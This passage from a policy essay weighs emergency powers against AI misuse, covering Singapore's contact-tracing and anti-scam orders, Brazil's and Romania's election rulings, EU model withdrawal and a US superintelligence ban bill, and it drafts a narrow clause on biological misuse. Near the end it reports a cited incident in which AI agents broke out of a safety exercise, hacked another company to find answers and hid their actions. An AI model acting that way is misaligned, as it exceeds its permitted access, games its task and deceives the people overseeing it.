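On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether criminal investigators could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), a junior home affairs minister, replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain "any data", including this. Nobody had decided to widen the scheme, but the police's general power was older than the app and no one had exempted the app from it.

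Malay Mail (2021) reports that the minister in charge of the project, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament the next day that the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. He said he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurance. If that is true, the case shows that even sincere promises can be unreliable. The Workers' Party asked why nobody else in government had corrected him for months.

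Balakrishnan took responsibility for the error but defended the access, saying it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). Few ministers would want to tell a victim's family that the state held evidence and refused to look at it. But the same argument would also justify police access to medical records or every conversation with a chatbot, and people had handed over the TraceTogether data because of the promise.

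MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a notice from the digital ministry, describes a bill the government introduced on 1 February to restrict police use of the data to serious offences. Parliament passed it the next day. The law lets police use the data for seven categories of crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. That is more than the public had been told, though police use of most other records is less restricted.

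In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, opposition member Giam (2021) worried that people would stop using the app and that contact tracing would suffer. Adoption figures can't show whether trust fell, because many public places soon required the app or token for entry. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except data from the murder case.

An AI company's safety logs are in much the same position. The company may state in its privacy policy that it keeps them only to detect misuse, but the policy doesn't bind a court or a police force with a general power to demand records.

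### Brazil's removal orders

In October 2022, Brazil was between the two rounds of a presidential election. The incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, had claimed without evidence for more than a year that the voting machines were open to fraud. Alexandre de Moraes, president of the court that runs Brazil's elections, said that disinformation complaints sent to platforms had risen by 1,671% since the 2020 elections, according to Congresso em Foco. The number of falsehoods may have risen by less.

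On 20 October, ten days before the run-off, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral gave itself new powers in *Resolução nº 23.714* (2022). The resolution banned sharing claims that affected the integrity of the election and were either known to be untrue or "gravely decontextualised". Platforms had two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour close to the vote, before fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour began. The court's president could extend an order to identical copies without a new request, as Brasil de Fato explains, and could suspend a platform that repeatedly disobeyed.

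Removing identical copies is the easiest part to defend, since judges have already ruled on the content and copies can reappear faster than lawyers can file new complaints. The definition is harder to defend. A week earlier, the court had ordered Twitter to remove a video attacking Bolsonaro's opponent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The judge in charge of the case had refused because he saw nothing untrue in it, but the majority overruled him. Moraes described the video as a "manipulation of true premises", according to Itabira Online. Plenty of honest campaigning selects true facts to support a misleading conclusion, and a rule that covers it leaves a great deal to the judges' personal judgment.

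The prosecutor-general's office, the Procuradoria-Geral da República, asked the Supreme Court to strike the resolution down. It objected that the electoral court had taken over the legislature's work, deprived people of an appeal and sidelined prosecutors. Justice Edson Fachin (2022) voted to keep the resolution in force. He argued that, with the run-off days away, the Supreme Court should defer to the electoral court and allow some regulatory experimentation. He added that online falsehoods spread between their discovery and removal, and that the rule did not restrict traditional media. He called this view preliminary, and most of his colleagues agreed with it.

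The Supreme Court later upheld the resolution in full. Review came within days, but it was most deferential when the power mattered most. Urgency was the reason both for the power and for not examining it closely. Three of the Supreme Court's eleven judges also sit on the electoral court, which makes the review less independent.

Later events showed that the threat was real. On 8 January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup. There is no comparison that would show whether the removals reduced the danger. The attack happened despite them, but it might have been worse without them.

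The resolution covers false content whether or not AI was used to make it, and most of the disputed material was ordinary video and text. But the resolution has a start date and no end date, and the court has since added rules on AI to its permanent regulations. For the 2026 elections, these include a ban on publishing synthetic content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The free-speech organisation Artigo 19 (2026) lists that ban among its concerns, along with a reversal of the burden of proof for irregular synthetic content. Under that reversal, a person accused of faking a genuine recording might have to prove, in the last days of a campaign, that it was real.

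### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

Two days later the president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu. They also recorded more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The reports compared the operation to Russian ones elsewhere but did not prove that Russia had run it.

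On 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the court annulled the whole election, including the first round it had just confirmed. Romanian law has a specific procedure for annulment, which requires a request with evidence within three days of the vote and fraud that could have changed the outcome. The court instead acted on its own initiative, relying on its general constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. It could therefore use an exceptional power without anyone declaring an emergency.

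The judges held that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. Iohannis defended the decision. Elena Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the run-off and stood to gain from his removal, condemned it as an attack on democracy.

Later evidence suggested both domestic and foreign involvement. Within weeks, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, then in government. The party had apparently paid for general messages about voting, which then helped Georgescu, so at least part of what looked like a foreign operation was funded domestically. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu with plotting against the constitutional order and described a Russian disinformation effort around the election. That made foreign involvement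 more credible, but the court did not have this evidence when it ruled.

Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. It clearly reached people, unlike most of the operations that AI companies have exposed, but that doesn't show Georgescu would have finished third without it. He may also have been popular with voters who were tired of the main parties.

The court's ruling lists artificial intelligence among the technologies misused, but the declassified reports mostly describe paid influencers, coordinated accounts and TikTok's recommendation system. Recommendation systems use AI, but recommending posts is different from generating propaganda. On the published evidence, the case is a poor example of an election overturned because of deepfakes or chatbots.

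In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said that a court should cancel an election only in exceptional circumstances, should set out the violations and the evidence, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to suspend the annulment. Election authorities barred him from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

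### The cost of acting too late

The pandemic is strong evidence that using emergency powers too late, or not at all, can also be dangerous. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, waiting a week means about five times as many cases. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also found that strict measures taken early enough might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

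Democracies may be especially prone to this. Edgell and colleagues cite two studies in which more democratic countries were slower to close schools and order lockdowns. Checks on power can also remove useful measures. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that courts sometimes forced governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were helping control the virus.

The harm from a delay depends on the threat. A release of a dangerous pathogen would resemble the first weeks of the pandemic, and an agency could lose control of the outbreak if it had to wait for new legislation before tracing contacts or halting suspicious DNA orders. In a scam, a family can lose its savings in an hour, but a bank with ordinary authority to hold payments can prevent that without emergency powers. Speed also matters in an election, but an early mistake by the authorities can do as much damage as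 the propaganda.

None of this shows that a power has to be broad. The British inquiry complained about timing, and most of the violations V-Dem recorded, such as harassing journalists, would not have sped up anyone's response. A health agency can have immediate authority to do four or five specific things and nothing else.

Acting late can also push a government towards more drastic measures. If Romanian officials had traced the undeclared payments to influencers during the campaign, the remedy might have been a fine, a label or the removal of some accounts. By December the court had few options between allowing the run-off and cancelling the votes of more than nine million people.

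## Drafting and reviewing an emergency power over AI misuse

An agency can use a narrow emergency power within minutes if a legislature wrote the power beforehand. The best-known guide to writing one is the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1985), which came from a 1984 meeting of 31 legal experts in Siracusa, Sicily. The Principles explain when a government may restrict the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined. They aren't binding, but courts and UN bodies often cite them.

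The Siracusa Principles distinguish two kinds of restriction. A limitation narrows a right in ordinary times, as a ban on fraudulent advertising does. A derogation suspends a right, and a government may use one only when an actual or imminent danger threatens "the life of the nation". The danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone never qualify, so financial losses from scams don't, however large. A deadly pathogen spreading through a country probably would qualify. An influence operation might qualify if it made a national election unworkable, but almost all the operations that AI companies have exposed fell far short of that.

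Most powers against AI misuse therefore have to pass the test for limitations, which lawyers call proportionality. The government has to prove that the restriction has a legitimate aim, that it is necessary, meaning no milder measure would work, and that its harm does not outweigh what it protects.

### Eight questions for the drafter

| Question | What the Principles require | What a clause on AI misuse should contain |
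|---|---|---|
| What evidence triggers the power? | An actual or imminent danger, judged objectively | A described kind of evidence, such as a specialist's finding |
| Who declares? | An official proclamation, under a procedure fixed in advance | A named office, acting on written advice |
| What may officials do? | Nothing more restrictive than the aim requires, with a separate case for each measure | A closed list of measures |
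| To whom? | No discrimination, and no wider an area than necessary | Named people, accounts or companies |
| For how long? | The shortest time that ends the emergency | An end date and a cap on renewals |
| Who reviews? | The legislature, promptly and regularly, with a remedy for people affected | A judge outside the agency, and a report to the legislature |
| What happens to the data? | No use of a restriction for another purpose | A limit on use that overrides other laws, and a deletion date |
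| Who gets compensation? | People who suffered injustice | A claims procedure and money to pay for it |

Several of these requirements strictly apply only to derogations, but they suit any urgent power. The row on data is partly interpretation, because the Principles predate large databases and have no specific rule about them.

The Principles don't allow a derogation merely because officials fear a potential danger. This seems to conflict with the pandemic's lesson that waiting for certainty leads to deaths. A drafter can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which early evidence is enough. For example, a specialist's finding that a user is trying to make a dangerous virus is evidence of an actual danger, even if it comes long before anyone falls ill, but a forecast that next year's model might help such a person is not.

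Time limits can apply to a single order, to the emergency as a whole or to the law that created the power. A sunset clause is the last kind, and ends the power unless the legislature renews it. Legislators can still renew it out of habit, so some constitutions make renewal progressively harder. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts 21 days. The National Assembly can extend it once by a simple majority, but every later extension needs the votes of 60% of its members. A government with a large enough majority could still meet that threshold. Hungary's last extension would have done so, with 127 of 199 possible votes, or about 64%.

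### Singapore's restriction orders

Some scam victims refuse to believe the police and keep sending money. Since 1 July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to block these victims' bank accounts. Hazel Poa, an opposition member of parliament, thought Singapore could be the first country to allow this. Singapore hasn't joined the Covenant, and the Covenant doesn't protect property as such, so the Principles serve here as a standard for assessing the power, not as law.

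The *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Parliament of Singapore, 2025) lets an officer issue a restriction order only if the officer has reason to believe that a person will transfer, withdraw or borrow money for a scammer. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, given how long police, relatives or others need to intervene. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025) lists facts that the police would consider, such as whether the person is still in contact with the scammer and still believes the story. These conditions make a good trigger because they concern one person and one predicted act, and someone else can check the facts.

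The Act is weaker on who decides. Sun, a junior home affairs minister, told parliament that orders would be a last resort and that the director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, would approve them. The Act contains neither safeguard and lets any police officer issue an order that meets the conditions, so a later government could drop both without asking parliament.

An order stops transfers, withdrawals and new credit. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), it goes by default to the seven largest retail banks, and the person under the order has to ask the police for money to live on. It also blocks joint accounts, so a husband can lose normal access to his money because his wife believes a scammer. It doesn't cover cryptocurrency that the victim already holds. In the first half of 2026, the five cryptocurrencies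 with the largest losses accounted for about S$64 million, or 16% of all reported losses, according to the Singapore Police Force.

Each order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it five times without a judge's approval, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. Sun said that the individual would be responsible after that, but the Act's rules on duration don't prevent a new order.

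The appeal is the weakest part. It goes to the Commissioner of Police, who can decide it on documents alone and whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal. The Commissioner heads the force that issued the order, although Sun presented this arrangement as a way to avoid a conflict of interest. A magistrate would be more independent and could be quick enough, because there are so few cases.

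The Act has no scheme to compensate someone whom the police wrongly restrict, and it protects banks from liability if they comply carefully and in good faith. Its rules on restriction orders also do not limit what the police can do with information they collect about the victim's finances.

#### Use in the first year

Sun expected five to ten orders a month, but the police issued 18 in the first 12 months, 15% to 30% of that forecast. Officers may have used the power sparingly, or they may have persuaded more people than expected. Sun said in 2025 that the police didn't track how often persuasion succeeded, so the number of orders isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

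The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) gives outcomes for the first 12 orders. By 15 February 2026, the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum period, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests.

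Only one of the three completed orders ended because the risk had passed. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and an order that reaches its limit may still have given a family time to protect some savings. The police could learn more by checking, with consent, how much each person sent to the scammer in the year after the order ended.

The outcomes are also relevant to whether a full block is necessary. A daily spending limit, or a block that let regular bills through, would be milder. Sun called the lack of such options "not ideal". In March 2026 the ministry said it wouldn't prioritise them because banks would need to change their systems significantly. It is fair to consider the cost of new software for a dozen people, but with so few, officials could also arrange payment of their regular bills by hand.

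### Overruling a competent adult

The people under these orders are adults who have not been found unable to manage their own affairs. Lim (2025), an opposition member, warned in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?* that the orders could be very intrusive, and wanted people to be able to opt out in advance or name a trusted relative to act for them. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, proposed an opt-out that would require a request in person, compulsory counselling and a 30-day wait. The government refused an opt-out. Sun replied that the police "cannot handhold the victim indefinitely" and that temporary orders already balanced protection against autonomy.

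A better defence is that deception undermines the choice itself. A woman who sends her savings to a fiancé who doesn't exist hasn't chosen to give them to a criminal. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* about a man starting to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought someone could hold the man back if there was no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger was uncertain, Mill thought the man should be free to cross once warned.

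That example supports the first 30 days better than the fifth extension. By the fifth extension, the police have had months to show the victim their evidence. If the victim is still unconvinced, the police can say that scammers coach victims to dismiss such evidence, so the deception is still going on, and in some cases they will be right. But they can say this in every case, including one where they are wrong about the fiancé. An independent person should therefore decide whether an order continues beyond the first month or two.

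Lim's opt-out would be fairly hard for scammers to exploit if people had to choose it before any scam began. Poa's could be riskier because a scammer might wait out the 30 days, though the counsellor would have a chance to intervene. The government could have accepted an advance opt-out and still protected nearly everyone, because few people would probably use it.

### A wider law in 2026

Singapore's Parliament widened the Act on 9 September 2026, as the journalist David Sun (2026) reports in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*. The *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) adds two kinds of order aimed at accounts and people that may be helping scammers. The Bill takes effect on a date the minister chooses.

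| | Restriction order, 2025 | Account disabling order, 2026 | Service limitation order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to believe that a victim will pay a scammer, and a need for protection | Suspicion that an account has served or will serve a scam | Suspicion that a person will use a service to help a scam |
| Effect | Blocks transfers, withdrawals and credit | Blocks chosen uses of a bank, phone or online account | Limits financial, phone or online services |
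| Longest period | 180 days | 60 days | 3 years |
| Who hears appeals | The Commissioner or a deputy commissioner | The Commissioner or a superintendent | The Commissioner or a superintendent |

Goh (2026) argued in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that the lower threshold lets the police disable an account before anyone loses money. This is an advantage because the money often moves on within minutes. But an officer can also order a company to disable every account that meets a condition, such as a certain number of transactions in a week, if the officer has reason to believe that such accounts are likely to be used for scams. The bill sets no maximum number of accounts, and a busy market trader might meet the same condition as a money launderer.

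Some important limits are again found in a minister's statements rather than in the bill. In a closing speech, Goh said that the police would use service limitation orders only against people under investigation or already dealt with for helping scammers, and that first offenders would generally face a one-year order. The bill allows orders of up to three years against anyone an officer suspects.

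The data rules are better than those of 2025. They let companies use the information in an order only to prevent or detect scam-related offences, but they leave a gap for any other use that another written law allows. Singapore's police got access to contact-tracing data through a general law of this kind. The government has agreed only to consider publishing statistics on the new orders and appeals.

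The same bill lets a computer program, including an AI system, issue directions to block scam websites and remove scam content. The head of the agency that uses the program is responsible for it. Appeals can reach a tribunal consisting of a judge or magistrate, which makes them more independent than appeals over bank accounts. Goh offered as reassurance that only six of over 70,000 website-blocking directions under the existing system in 2026 led to a request for reconsideration. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because most of the owners are probably scammers, who won't complain, and an honest owner abroad may never discover the block. An audit of a random sample would estimate the error rate.

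An older power matters more than any of these. Fadli Fawzi, an opposition member, pointed out in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) that the Criminal Procedure Code already lets police inspectors freeze accounts with no maximum period and no appeal, though people can ask a court to release money for necessities. He said that the police's anti-scam command froze more than 15,000 accounts in 2025. Even a perfect law on restriction orders would do little for those account holders. A drafter who adds a narrow power should also decide whether officials may keep using a broader one for the same purpose.

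### Powers to withdraw or ban AI models

Some laws and bills would act on the AI itself. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but it may ask for withdrawal, a harsher step, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The article also sets no time limit. A hospital that had built its software on the model would depend on the Commission choosing to restrict only the dangerous functions.

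The American licence order on Anthropic's models went wrong on the question of whom it covered, because it selected people by nationality.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader restriction, which has not become law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, a temporary pause in advanced AI development, and a search for international agreements. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

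Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines an AI system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams adds that the bill would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

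The published definition could cover systems that already exist. Leading models match or exceed people at many tasks, and the summary includes no test for when a range of tasks becomes "broad". The Siracusa Principles require laws that restrict rights to be clear, which is especially important when an engineer who misjudges what the law covers could go to prison.

The sponsors argue that companies admit they don't fully understand systems that are already escaping their control. They cite an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing. If such systems can't be recalled once they exist, a government has to act before a catastrophe happens.

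That is a serious argument for strict rules, but it strengthens the broad reading of the definition. If current agents show the danger, the ban probably covers them. The sponsors could openly defend a ban on some existing products. Otherwise they need a narrower trigger, such as a defined test of whether a system resists shutdown.

The bill rightly has Congress decide in public whether to declare an emergency, instead of leaving the decision to a president. Its pause is harder to defend, because it would last until a new federal regulator had set rules, and Congress could make it permanent by never funding the regulator. A separate bill from March goes further. It would halt data-centre construction until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

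This is a sunset clause in reverse, because the restriction continues if legislators do nothing. Supporters could reply that an ordinary sunset would encourage companies to block new rules and wait, whereas this version gives them a reason to want a law passed. That argument is partly persuasive, but it means using a restriction as a bargaining tool, which would also harm builders and small firms. An 18-month pause that Congress could renew once would still put pressure on companies.

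### Rewriting a broad clause

Suppose a government proposes this clause: "In an emergency, the minister may take any measure necessary against AI-enabled harm." The word "necessary" would do little to limit the minister, who would judge what was necessary, at least until a court heard a case. The clause could also reach almost any modern fraud or political campaign, since almost all of them involve some AI.

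| Threat | What the clause would permit | Who else it would hurt | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Freezing every account that receives money from strangers; closing all voice-cloning services | Small traders; people who speak through a cloned voice after an illness | Short payment holds under ordinary law |
| Propaganda | Removing any post that software labels as AI-generated; closing a news site that translates with AI | Opposition candidates and journalists | Removal of fake accounts by platforms; public exposure with evidence |
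| Biological misuse | Blocking all biology questions; keeping every scientist's conversations indefinitely | Doctors and vaccine researchers | A fast power over particular accounts, model functions and DNA orders |

Only biological misuse needs an emergency power. Banks can hold payments every day under ordinary rules, and a minister who can remove political posts in an emergency is more dangerous than most influence operations. The rewritten clause therefore leaves out scams and propaganda:

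1. The health minister may make an order if the chief medical officer and the head of the biosecurity agency both certify two things in writing. Specific evidence shows that someone is using an AI model to make or release a pathogen or toxin on the attached list, and ordinary powers would be too slow.
2. The order may require a named AI company to suspend named accounts and hand over their records, and a named DNA supplier to hold named orders. If that would not be enough, it may also require the company to switch off named biological functions of a model. It may require nothing else.
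3. The order takes effect at once and ends after 72 hours unless a judge confirms it. The judge may confirm it for up to 14 days at a time and 56 days in total. Any longer period, or a new order on the same evidence, needs a vote in parliament.
4. Anyone affected may ask the judge to end or narrow the order, and the government must prove that it is still necessary. The minister reports each order to parliament within seven days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
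5. Despite any other law, officials may use the records only to stop or prosecute the threat named in the order. They must delete the records 90 days after the order ends, except those that a prosecution, appeal or compensation claim still needs.
6. The state pays the direct losses of anyone who had no part in the threat, from a central fund.
7. This clause expires after two years. Parliament may renew it only after an independent report on every order.

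A judge reviews the minister's decision afterwards, so review doesn't delay the first response. The phrase "despite any other law" closes the gap that Singapore's contact-tracing promise left. A central fund pays claims because an agency that had to pay them from its own budget might hesitate to act in a real emergency.

The numbers are matters of judgement, and each safeguard has a drawback. Suppose each of the two officials would wrongly certify 10% of false alarms and wrongly reject 5% of real threats. If their mistakes were independent, requiring both signatures would cut wrongful orders from 10% of false alarms to 1% but raise missed threats from 5% to almost 10%. A country more worried about delay than error could accept one signature and give the judge 24 hours instead of 72.

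Under the narrow version, the government can't freeze a fraud ring's accounts or take down a foreign operation's posts two days before an election. If the ordinary law on payments or fake accounts is weak, legislators will have to improve it separately. The government also can't use the clause against an organism that isn't on the list, so an attacker with a new toxin might escape it until someone updates the list. If a suspect moves to a second company's model, officials need a second order. They can do nothing about an open-weight model already on the suspect's computer, though the broad clause wouldn't have let them recall it either.

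The most serious drawback of this clause is that the minister could not use it to withdraw a model that nobody has yet misused. If tests showed that a new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, there would still be no evidence about a particular person, which the clause requires. The broad clause would allow withdrawal the same day. A legislature that wants this power should write a separate law on releasing models. That law should define the test, allow a short suspension while independent experts repeat it, and give the company a hearing before the suspension becomes permanent.
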